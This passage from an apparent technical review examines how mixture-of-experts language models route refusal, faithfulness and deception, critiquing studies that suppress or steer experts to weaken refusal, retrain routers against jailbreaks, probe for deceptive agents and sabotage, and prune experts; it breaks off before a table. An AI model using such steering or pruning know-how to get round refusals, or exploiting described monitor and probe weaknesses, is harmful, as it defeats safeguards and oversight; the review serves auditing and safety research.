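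Lai and colleagues also tried to strengthen the experts they had found. *SAFEx* reports that light retraining aimed at the selected groups, rather than the full model, made models refuse more adversarial prompts.

Siddiky ran a similar test on Mixtral, with 100 pairs of outputs for each of two ways of choosing experts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 when experts were chosen by activation and from 34 to 22 when they were chosen by gradient. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The drop from 24 to 14 is unlikely to be chance if ten refusals disappeared and no new ones appeared (p = 0.002), but chance is a more plausible explanation if 20 disappeared and ten appeared (p of about 0.1).

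The experts Siddiky suppressed were ones the router used more on benign prompts. Someone looking for refusal experts in a routing log would probably have started with the ones it used more on harmful prompts.

### Steering refusal through one expert

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut and colleagues changed what experts contribute instead of switching them off. They built on a known result from dense models, where one direction in the hidden state separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and shifting the hidden state against that direction weakens refusal. Applying the same kind of shift to a whole layer made gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE comply with 66% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the system prompt. Marbut and colleagues then tested how much of this effect a direction taken from a single expert's output could produce.

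When the layer and token position could be chosen freely, one expert recovered 78% of the full-layer effect on average. At the layer and position that worked best for the whole layer, one expert recovered only 54%, and all of the layer's selected experts together recovered 61%. The tests used 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark, and the judge could label incoherent text as a "non-response", so the design meets two of the requirements for a fair test.

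The percentages are harder to interpret than they look. Marbut and colleagues divide the compliance rate under expert steering by the rate under full-layer steering, without subtracting the compliance of the unsteered model. OLMoE with no system prompt already complied with 64% of the requests, so an intervention that did nothing would have "recovered" 71% of the effect. Averaged over the three models and three system-prompt settings, doing nothing would score 27%. A fairer measure counts only the change:

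$$\text{recovery} = \frac{c_{\text{expert}} - c_0}{c_{\text{layer}} - c_0}$$

Here $c_0$ is the unsteered model's compliance rate, and the other two are the rates under expert and full-layer steering. Applying this to the published figures gives:

| | gpt-oss-20b | Mixtral | OLMoE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free location, as published | 75% | 72% | 89% | 78% |
| Free location, change only | 74% | 68% | 78% | 73% |
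| Full-layer location, as published | 46% | 20% | 97% | 54% |
| Full-layer location, change only | 45% | −4% | 93% | 45% |

The gap between free and fixed locations remains after the correction, but the fixed-location average doesn't represent any of the models well. At that location, one expert accounted for nearly all of the effect in OLMoE and none of it in Mixtral. OLMoE also refused least often before the intervention, so there was less refusal to overcome.

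The structure of a layer suggests that the missing part of the effect comes from refusal signals that attention or earlier layers have already written into the hidden state. These signals bypass the experts. Full-layer steering uses a direction found in the layer's whole output, which includes them, while expert steering uses only what the experts add to the hidden state. A routing log records these signals only indirectly, through their effect on the scores of this router and later ones. None of these three models has shared experts, whose contribution a routing log also would not capture.

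Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold refusals learned in training, while attention brings in refusals caused by instructions in the system prompt. In support, the fixed-location methods recovered 76% of the effect without a system prompt but only about half with safety instructions. Part of this decline occurs because safety instructions also lower the unsteered models' baseline compliance. Measured as the change from that baseline, recovery falls from about 55% to just over 40%. A direct test would have to isolate attention's contribution, which they leave to future work.

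The expert that steers best also may not be one that the model normally relies on. Marbut and colleagues found each expert's direction by running it on every token, including tokens that the router would have sent to other experts. An expert's input already contains information about harmfulness, so its output can carry that information even if the expert didn't produce it and isn't necessary for refusal.

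Differences in routing between harmful and harmless prompts were only weakly and inconsistently related to the steering score, with rank correlations from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine settings. In gpt-oss-20b without a system prompt, steering through experts with large routing differences produced 32% compliance on average, compared with 12% for other experts chosen at random. But in Mixtral with a short safety instruction, steering through the random experts produced 21% compliance, compared with 4% for those with large routing differences.

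### Safety training that reroutes requests

If a model's answer depends on which experts run, safety training could increase refusals just by changing the routing. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that this happens in ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters at once. The router learns to send harmful requests to experts that already handle them safely, while the experts responsible for harmful answers stay largely unrepaired. A new jailbreak that reaches those experts could then succeed.

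To test this, they recorded how the original OLMoE routed jailbreak prompts during prefill. They forced the same routing on the retrained models and let them write their answers normally. The table shows the share of safe answers, including for RASA, the alternative training method that Liang and colleagues propose:

| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
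|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Nested stories | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the old routing after full fine-tuning removed half to three-quarters of the safety gain, so that portion depended at least partly on the new routing. Liang and colleagues saw a similar drop of about 0.4 in Mixtral.

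RASA tries to close off this shortcut by training experts and routers in turn:

- It looks for experts that run more often on a successful jailbreak than on the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses.
- It freezes the router and trains only these experts, 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreaks.
- It freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks like plain requests.

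The router's loss in the last step compares the average routing probabilities for plain requests, $\bar{p}_{\text{plain}}$, with those for jailbreaks, $\bar{p}_{\text{jail}}$, over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\bar{p}^{(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar{p}^{(l)}_{\text{jail}}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

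After RASA training on all three types of jailbreak, OLMoE gave safe answers to 98% to 100% of held-out requests, compared with 13% to 50% with an earlier method that only adjusts routing during use and 18% to 53% with the routing regularization of Kim and colleagues. The second comparison is a little unfair, because Kim and colleagues designed their method to preserve safety during later fine-tuning, not to block jailbreaks. On a separate set of harmful requests, 87% to 99% of the RASA-trained model's answers were safe. Against an adaptive attack that develops over several turns of conversation, only 20% were safe, or 45% to 55% with an extended version of RASA.

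RASA makes models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The rate rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Full fine-tuning raised it to between 50% and 97%, so its nearly perfect safety scores came partly from refusing too much.

The routing test somewhat favours RASA. Full fine-tuning changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA did, so restoring the old routing disturbed the fully fine-tuned model much more. Experts and routers that trained together may also work badly when separated, even if there is no shortcut. A fairer test would change the routing by the same amount in both models. Full fine-tuning also reduced the use of the suspect experts by only 15% to 18%.

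Liang and colleagues included a random-expert control. Restoring the selected experts in the RASA model to their original weights cut safe answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts cut them only to 92%. But RASA trains only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had no changes to undo. The control shows that the new refusals are in the experts RASA trained, which is unsurprising, and gives little evidence of where refusal was before. Moving the retrained experts into the original model was more informative, raising safe answers from 10% to 74%.

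Liang and colleagues call the experts that RASA selects "safety-critical", the same term *SAFEx* uses, but the two methods select for nearly opposite properties. *SAFEx* selects experts that are active when the model refuses and less active under a jailbreak, while RASA selects experts that are more active under a successful jailbreak. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts that RASA trained were in the first four layers. Routing in early layers depends heavily on the tokens themselves, so many of these experts may be responding to the unusual text of jailbreaks rather than to harmful content.

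### Putting refusal in shared experts

Another way to stop safety from depending on the router is to train the experts that always run. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, trained only the shared experts of four models, using about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This changed at most 0.25% of the parameters and left the routers and routed experts untouched. The table shows how often each model complied:

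| Model | Harmful requests, before | After | Jailbreaks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 31.9% | 24.0% |

Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point. Jailbreaks remained a serious problem in every model.

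Meng and colleagues tested whether the location mattered by training routed and shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE with SEAL++, a variant of the method that discourages changes to neurons already linked to safety. With about the same number of trainable parameters, training routed experts reduced compliance with harmful requests from 27.5% to 22.2%, while training shared experts reduced it to 13.1%. Training four to five times as many parameters in routed experts reduced it only to 18.8%, and training both kinds together reduced it to 8.2%.

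Neurons that respond more to harmful prompts were slightly rarer in shared experts than in routed ones in all four models, so this result doesn't show that refusal was originally concentrated in shared experts. Their advantage probably comes from processing every token, which gives them more training signal and lets them influence every answer. Their effectiveness is a problem for auditors because the list of selected experts leaves out shared ones.

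Qwen3.5 is a puzzling exception to the general benefit. The original model complied with 5.8% of harmful requests before Meng and colleagues disabled the harm-related neurons in its routed experts, and 5.9% after. With those neurons disabled, the model with trained shared experts complied with 13.2%. They say this is because safety in Qwen3.5 is mostly in the routed experts, but in that case disabling the neurons should have raised the original model's compliance too. More likely, the original model had several ways to arrive at a refusal, and the new training made it depend more on some of them.

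### A few experts or many

A large effect from switching off a few experts doesn't prove that refusal is concentrated in them. Suppose ten experts each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the total is above 8.5. Switching off any two of them stops the refusal, even though they contribute only a fifth of the score. If refusal were concentrated in two particular experts, switching off two others would do nothing, so telling these cases apart requires a comparison with other experts.

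*SAFEx* offers moderate evidence that refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B is somewhat concentrated in a few experts, because disabling 12 experts reduced refusals three times as much as disabling a different list of 15. But the model kept about three quarters of its refusals without the 12, so refusal must also depend on other parts of the model, whether other experts or attention.

The steering results fit a distributed signal better. Steering one expert can have a large effect, but the best expert is often not in the layer where full-layer steering works best, and its location changes with the system prompt. Steering at any of several places therefore seems to be enough to change the answer. Marbut and colleagues also conclude that refusal is spread unevenly over the model. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though models differ greatly.

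Developers can also change how concentrated refusal is. *MESA*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes safety training that spreads responsibility for refusal over more experts, starting with those whose other functions it would disrupt least. RASA and SEAL also put refusals into experts that their developers chose. An expert that matters for refusal in one version of a model may therefore not matter in the next, so an auditor would have to repeat the intervention tests after each round of safety training.

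## Routing in unfaithful and deceptive answers

A lie is often harder to spot in a model's output than a refusal, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. Routing logs would be very useful to auditors who could use them to distinguish lies from mistakes. So far, researchers have mostly studied routing when a model ignores a document it has been given or gets a fact wrong, neither of which is deception.

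### Unfaithful, mistaken and deceptive answers

An answer is faithful if it follows the document the user supplies. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, give the example of a document that names Google as the developer of the iPod. If the user then asks who developed it, the correct answer, "Apple", is unfaithful. Without the document, a model might answer "Google" because it has the fact wrong. The answer is deceptive only if the model represents Apple as the developer and answers "Google" anyway.

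| Situation | Answer | Follows the document | True | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document names Google | Apple | No | Yes | No |
| Document names Google | Google | Yes | No | No |
| No document, model has the fact wrong | Google | – | No | No |
| No document, model represents Apple as the developer | Google | – | No | Yes |

A detector of unfaithful answers would flag the first row, where the model told the truth, and has nothing to check in the last.

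### Experts that follow the document

Fayyaz and colleagues gave six MoE models questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without the passage that contains the answer. They compared how often each expert ran on the question's tokens. They treated experts that ran more often with the passage as linked to using documents, and those that ran more often without it as linked to answering from memory. They then adjusted the router's scores to favour the first group or avoid the second, and measured on five benchmarks how often answers followed the document.

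The table shows the changes in percentage points. MQuAKE pairs a false statement with a question about it. In the Unanswerable benchmark, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply "unanswerable". The control is ordinary reading comprehension.

| Model | Experts forced on / off | All experts | Average of five benchmarks | MQuAKE | Unanswerable | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
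| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 / 500 | 6,144 | +10.8 | +16 | +12 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 / 100 | 4,608 | +10.6 | +14 | +6 | +3 |
| OLMoE | 0 / 50 | 1,024 | +3.2 | −3 | +12 | −1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 / 50 | 768 | +6.2 | +16 | −4 | −4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 10 / 75 | 512 | +8.2 | +21 | +10 | −3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 / 100 | 256 | +4.2 | +27 | −21 | −7 |

The average gain over all models and benchmarks is about 7 points. The 27-point gain reported in the abstract is Mixtral's on MQuAKE, where its score rose from 47% to 74%. Mixtral also had the worst side effects, and the intervention changed the routing of 110 of its 256 experts, so this result is hardly evidence that a few experts control faithfulness. Mixtral's drop on Unanswerable suggests that it became more inclined to take an answer from the passage, whether or not the passage contained one. But three other models improved by 10 to 12 points on Unanswerable.

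Fayyaz and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which experts to switch off in Qwen3. Switching off the 500 experts with the largest differences in use raised the MQuAKE score from 81% to 97%, while switching off 500 chosen by a log-odds ratio raised it only to 82%. The choice of experts matters, but the log-odds ratio tends to pick rarely used experts, and switching those off would change little.

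The routing difference is harder to interpret than the steering results. Adding a passage moves the question to a later position and introduces its topic in advance, so routing on the question could change even if the model never used the passage. A passage on the same topic without the answer would be a good control. The counts also come from prefill and don't show whether a particular answer will follow the document.

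### Retraining the router to find experts

Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, argue that load balancing can keep a router from picking the experts that use documents best. In their method, Router Lens, they train only the model's routers on questions with documents, and label the experts that the retrained routers use most "context-faithful".

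Retraining the routers raised scores greatly. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. In NQ-Swap, the passage contains a substituted answer, so the model has to follow the passage even though it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

| Model | SQuAD, before | After | NQ-Swap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.6 | 80.5 | 28.1 | 76.4 |
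| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.2 | 83.6 | 27.4 | 82.2 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 45.8 | 80.5 | 42.8 | 71.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.1 | 49.6 | 16.3 | 64.1 |

The experts didn't change, so they could already do much of the task when the router chose them well. But some of the gain may come from the routers learning to produce short answers, since exact match gives no credit for "The developer was Apple" if the expected answer is "Apple". Before retraining, OLMoE scored 26.6 on SQuAD by exact match but 49.4 by a measure that gives credit for shared words.

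Bai and colleagues tested whether the labelled experts mattered by setting their weights to zero in the retrained models. Exact match on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM. Blocking the same number of the original router's preferred experts lowered the score less. But the labelled experts are by definition those the retrained router uses most, so the comparison doesn't control for how much each set of experts is used. Blocking the labelled experts on questions without a document would show whether they matter for documents in particular.

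Another of their experiments suggests that the labels add little. They fine-tuned the labelled experts in four models on five datasets and compared the results with those of an earlier method that picks experts using the original router. The exact-match scores differed by no more than 2.7 points in all 20 cases, although the new method scored higher in 17.

A more basic problem for an auditor is that Router Lens takes its labels from a retrained router, while a routing log records which experts the deployed router selected. If Bai and colleagues are right about load balancing, the deployed router may often fail to select the experts that would have followed the document.

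### Routing and factual errors

Something similar may happen when a model gets a fact wrong. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, argue that routers favour common patterns in text and give low scores to experts that hold rare facts. They measured an expert's importance on tokens that the model found hard to predict:

$$\text{impact}_e = \frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t \in T_e}\left(\ell_t^{-e} - \ell_t\right)$$

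$T_e$ is the set of hard tokens on which expert $e$ ran, $\ell_t$ is the model's prediction loss on token $t$, and $\ell_t^{-e}$ is the loss after removing the expert and sharing its weight among the others. Some high-impact experts had low router scores on average. Hu and colleagues added a small bonus for impact to the router's scores and moved some computation between layers without changing the total number of active experts.

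Average scores on factual benchmarks rose by 1.9 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5.5 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.9 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the DeepSeek gain came from two of the three scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the other four scores rose by only 1.0 point on average. The impact measure covers only tokens on which the expert ran, so the evidence that an expert would help where the router did not select it comes from these modest gains.

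If Hu and colleagues are right, an expert's absence from the log may indicate a factual error. To detect this, an auditor would need to know which expert should have run, which is much harder than identifying one that did.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, tried to detect such errors directly. Hallucinations, in their usage, are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. They recorded internal signals while OLMoE and Gemma 4 26B wrote short answers, and had another language model mark the hallucinated parts. They trained classifiers on questions from 2024 and 2025, then tested them on questions from 2026 and on four other datasets. The table gives the AUROC for whole answers, averaged over the five test sets:

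| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Gini impurity of expert use | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| All signals combined (InnerExpert) | 0.882 | 0.912 |
| HaluNet, which uses no routing data | 0.851 | 0.901 |

InnerExpert beats HaluNet by 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma. Its advantage might not come from routing, because it also uses attention, hidden states and the outputs of individual experts. Retraining it without the routing signals would show how much they contribute. InnerExpert's AUROC for locating individual hallucinated tokens is lower, at about 0.75.

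Router entropy measures how widely the router spreads its probability over experts. On Gemma, hallucinated answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. An auditor who used high entropy to flag hallucinations, though that is a natural choice, would therefore do worse than chance.

The other two signals are less independent than they look. If $u_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the routing weight so far in the answer, then

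$$\text{Gini impurity} = 1 - \sum_i u_i^2, \qquad \text{effective number} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

Both increase with the same sum, so they rank tokens identically within a layer. The gap between 0.599 and 0.685 on OLMoE must therefore come from how the scores are combined across layers and tokens, which suggests that results based on a single signal are fragile.

Answer length could also explain part of the result. Longer answers usually involve more experts, because expert use accumulates as the model writes, and they also have more chances to contain an error. Fonseca and colleagues don't include answer length among their baselines.

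Changing the router might produce a better uncertainty signal. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) replaced the fixed choice of experts in a 3-billion-parameter model with a probability distribution over choices. This improved the model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) and made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. However, an auditor of an existing model has to work with that model's router.

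### Deception probes read hidden states

There seems to be no published study of how MoE models route tokens when lying, and the routing research covered here doesn't address sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), hidden objectives or awareness of being tested. Researchers who try to detect deception from a model's internals usually train probes on hidden states instead of examining routing.

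These probes can work on large MoE models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports results for nine models, including the MoE models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps that followed the start of sabotage than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

The same work includes a test that comes close to deception in the strict sense. The researchers ask a model an exam question, then pressure it to give a different answer. If the model gives in, its new answer conflicts with a belief it has already expressed, although the pressure could also have changed that belief. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model upwards, one type of probe and a score based on the model's own report both performed near the ceiling. To be useful here, a routing probe would have to need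 less compute than asking the model, or be harder to fool.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect deception poorly at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even at the 2% rate, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

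That probe read the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash, an MoE model, while GLM processed transcripts of runs by Google's Gemini. Gemini had made the false statements, not GLM. The result shows that GLM's hidden states contain information about deception in text it reads, which could be quite different from a sign that GLM itself is lying.

### A test for routing and deception

A convincing test needs honest and deceptive answers with the same wording. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a dataset of 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are identical in both versions, and only the background information in the system prompt makes one answer a lie. They tested a dense model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the design would suit an MoE model too.

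One weakness is that a probe could learn to recognize the background information instead of the lie. Varying the model's incentive as well would fix this. In the example below, a buyer asks about a used car, and the model plays either the seller or a rival dealer who wants to spoil the sale:

| Model's role | Car's history in the prompt | Model's answer | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | No accident | "It has never been in an accident." | Yes |
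| Seller | Accident | "It has never been in an accident." | No |
| Rival | Accident | "It has been in an accident." | Yes |
| Rival | No accident | "It has been in an accident." | No |

With equal numbers of each case, neither the role, the history, the answer nor any weighted sum of them predicts a lie, so a linear probe that picked up only these features would get an AUROC of 0.5. This balanced design rules out the differences in topic and wording that make comparisons of harmful and benign prompts hard to interpret.

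The model should write the answers itself, because processing a prepared lie may differ from producing one. Researchers could keep the cases in which its honest and deceptive answers happen to use the same words, and check with a neutral question that it can state the relevant facts correctly, such as the car's history. They should also include honest mistakes, because a probe that gives these the same scores as lies is detecting falsehood rather than deception.

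For every generated token, the researchers would record the router logits, the chosen experts and the hidden state that the router reads. They would train the same kind of probe on each of the three. Routing can't contain more information about deception than the hidden states do, so the comparison would measure how much of that information the routing retains. Models such as gpt-oss-20b write out their reasoning first, and that text may contain an explicit plan to lie, so the final answer needs a separate analysis.

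The probes also have to work on kinds of deception absent from their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception, which suggests that success on one kind may not carry over to others. *The Point of No Return* (2026) provides suitable test material for gpt-oss-20b. It describes five settings in which deception is useful to a model but nobody tells it to deceive, including a bluffing game, investment advice and car sales. A researcher could train on four of the settings and test on the fifth. The chance that a model will deceive often stays steady for much of its reasoning and then changes abruptly at the end of a sentence, so those sentences are a good place to look for a change in routing.

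A routing probe might fail on a new setting because the router does not respond to deception there, or because it responds in a different way. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses an "upper-bound" probe, trained on half of the new data and tested on the other half, that could distinguish these cases. If this probe also scored near 0.5 on the routing records but did well on hidden states, the router would probably be discarding the signal. If it did well on both, the routing would contain a signal that the original probe had failed to generalize to.

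The test would need far more honest answers than deceptive ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 100 honest answers would produce one false alarm, too few to compare two probes, while 5,000 would produce about 50, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

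## What removing experts by pruning shows

Developers prune MoE models to save memory, permanently removing some experts and leaving the router to choose among the rest. An MoE model runs only a few experts on each token but has to keep all of them loaded, so Moonshot's Kimi-K2 needs memory for about a trillion parameters to use 32 billion at a time. Pruning is also a much larger version of the tests that temporarily switch off experts to study refusal. A pruned model may lack thousands of experts, and its failures are evidence about what those experts did.

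### How developers choose what to delete

A pruning method runs the model on a sample of text, called the calibration data, scores every expert, and deletes the lowest-scoring ones in each layer. The simplest score is frequency, the number of tokens for which the router picks the expert. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score an expert by the average size of its contribution when it runs:

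$$\text{REAP}_e = \frac{1}{|T_e|}\sum_{t \in T_e} s_{e,t}\, \|\text{FFN}_e(h_t)\|_2$$

Here $T_e$ is the set of calibration tokens routed to expert $e$, $s_{e,t}$ is the router's weight for that expert on token $t$, and $\|\text{FFN}_e(h_t)\|_2$ is the size of the expert's output. Suppose expert A runs on 20% of tokens with an average weighted output of 0.5, and expert B runs on 1% with an average of 3. Frequency pruning deletes B first, while REAP deletes A first. An expert that matters mainly for refusals would presumably be more like B, running rarely but with a large weighted output when it does.

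The size of an expert's contribution doesn't show how easily other experts could replace it. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) proves this with three equally weighted experts that output 8, 3 and 10, so that the layer's output is 7. Deleting the smallest, 3, shifts the output to 9, while deleting the 8 shifts it only to 6.5. If the third expert outputs −10 instead, deleting the 3 becomes the least harmful choice. The sizes and weights are the same in both cases, so no score that uses only those can always be right.

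Their own score measures how far the layer's output, $c$, moves when expert $i$ disappears and the next-ranked expert, $r$, takes its place:

$$\delta_i = \frac{\|w_i(f_i - c) - w_r(f_r - c)\|_2}{1 - w_i + w_r}$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_r$ are the two experts' weights. The damage is zero when the two terms in the numerator match, however often expert $i$ was used. The formula is exact for one deletion in one layer, but the combined effect of many deletions is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

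The score used to choose which experts to delete greatly affects how necessary experts look. When Song and Zheng deleted half the experts of GLM-4.7-Flash by frequency, the model's result on a maths competition fell from 31.7 to 0. When they chose the half using RAZOR, it fell only to 30.8. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that maths needs more than half of the experts.

### Half the experts, most of the code

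Lasby and colleagues tested pruning on two very large models: Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 160 routed experts per layer, and Kimi-K2, which has 384. Their calibration data for models of this size included code, function calls and records of software repair. The table gives percentage scores after they removed half the experts without retraining. SWE-Bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real software bugs.

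| Benchmark | Qwen3-Coder, original | Frequency | REAP | Kimi-K2, original | Frequency | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 63.6 | 1.0 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 5.6 | 62.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.0 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 57.6 |
| Tool use, overall | 69.0 | 19.7 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Tool use over several turns | 38.0 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 0.3 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 50.6 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 43.9 | 64.3 |

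After pruning with REAP, Kimi-K2 generated code almost as well as before but lost more than half of its score on multi-turn tool use. When the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B was pruned after calibration on code, its code generation score fell from 55.8 to 54.1, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 72.1 to 50.3. A developer who checked only the code benchmarks would have missed most of the loss.

Calibration data matters as much as the pruning score. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, the pruned models' accuracy on code collapsed. Some scored zero because they no longer produced coherent output.

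Before inferring that the surviving half are the "code experts", an audit needs to compare them with a random half. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, where they pruned four models for biomedical use. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, lost 18.8% of its score on biomedical writing tasks when a random half were removed. It lost almost nothing when the pruning method used calibration data. The choice of experts therefore matters, but about four fifths of this model's performance didn't depend on it. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, random pruning reduced the score by 75.1%.

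### What each outcome can mean

If a model does as well without an expert as with it, the expert may be redundant, or the test may not have required what the expert does. Two experts that can each do the same job will both look unnecessary when removed separately, even if the model fails when both are removed.

Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts in the last two layers. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but far more on generated answers, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written them. The 20 deleted experts looked redundant only because the prompts didn't include the kind of text they help predict. A refusal is also generated text, so an auditor who measured loss only on harmful prompts could easily conclude that an expert is dispensable when refusals depend on it.

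A loss in performance is just as ambiguous, because removing either a specialized expert or one that every task needs would cause it. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek treats high sensitivity to the removal of top experts as a sign of specialization, because it implies that other experts can't replace them. But the "standing committee" of experts that Wang, Xu and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be needed for every task, since switching it off in just one layer could make exam accuracy collapse.

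Experts whose removal damages the model's general abilities are the right control for a claim about safety. Suppose deleting either expert A or expert B lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 60%. Deleting A also halves the model's scores in maths, code and grammar, so the lost refusals are probably part of general damage. Deleting B leaves those scores unchanged, which makes B a much better candidate for a safety-critical expert. An auditor therefore needs the results on unrelated tasks as well as the drop in refusals.

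Few experts are likely to look as clean as B. If experts serve mixed functions, as Lasy and colleagues argue, deleting one can harm several functions at once, which makes a whole expert a rather coarse unit for testing necessity. Zhou and colleagues therefore pruned individual neurons instead. On GLM-4.7-Flash, keeping 75% of the neurons averaged 2.91 points higher than REAP across 11 tasks.

### Truthfulness and bias after pruning

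Yamaguchi and colleagues calibrated pruning on 128 biomedical examples and then checked whether the pruned models' outputs were still truthful. Outputs from Qwen3 and Qwen3.6 stayed mostly truthful with up to about half the experts removed, as long as the pruning method took account of the router's weights. Nemotron 3 Nano's outputs became less reliable. At 50% pruning, the share of its literature summaries with unsupported content rose from 20.1% to 44.7%, while ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, fell only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.137.

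The pruning method affected scores on a test in which each question comes with a randomly suggested answer and the model has to avoid false confidence in it. With half its experts pruned, Qwen3 scored 47.2% when the method combined output size, router weights and the change in the hidden state, but 20.7% when it used output size alone.

Outside biomedicine, removing far fewer experts was enough to harm performance. Removing four of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts per layer cut its general scores by 32.4% on average. With 12 removed, unsupported content in its news summaries rose from 1.3% to 11.1%. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute this to the calibration data, which rarely activates general-purpose experts, so the method deletes them.

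The judges were language models, and a small check against human judgments suggests that they are reliable only for serious damage. On the eight lightly pruned examples, agreement between the judges and people was no better than chance. A Qwen3 model with only a quarter of its experts removed changed "ng/ml" to "mg/ml", an error by a factor of a million, and only one of the three judges flagged it.

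Multiple-choice tests of bias and ethics can be even less informative. In one comparison in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026), removing a random half of the experts cut accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 60.6% to 47.0%. The TruthfulQA score fell only from 58.6% to 56.1%, and the score on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgement, rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. Random deletion is unlikely to have improved the model's ethics. Guessing would score 50% on a two-choice test like Moral Stories, so the original score could not have fallen much even if the deletion had damaged the model's moral judgement.

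*Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* reports a similar problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Some heavily pruned models looked more stable on fairness benchmarks even though their written answers differed more from the original model's. The greatest instability came from HC-SMoE, which merges similar experts instead of deleting them.

*Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability* (2026) suggests that deliberately deleting biased experts would work badly. Routing in the MoE models it covers responds to demographic content, but the same groups of experts carry both stereotypes and knowledge, and control over stereotypes at the router didn't extend to generated text.

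### Refusal with fewer experts

The most careful measurements of refusal come from a kind of compression milder than pruning. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) kept every expert but ran only about two thirds of the usual number on each token, a setting that other researchers recommend for speed. They gave each model 472 harmful requests, each wrapped in a known jailbreak prompt that tells the model not to refuse. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully, according to an automated judge. The last column shows whether the model rescales the weights of the active experts so that they add up to a fixed total.

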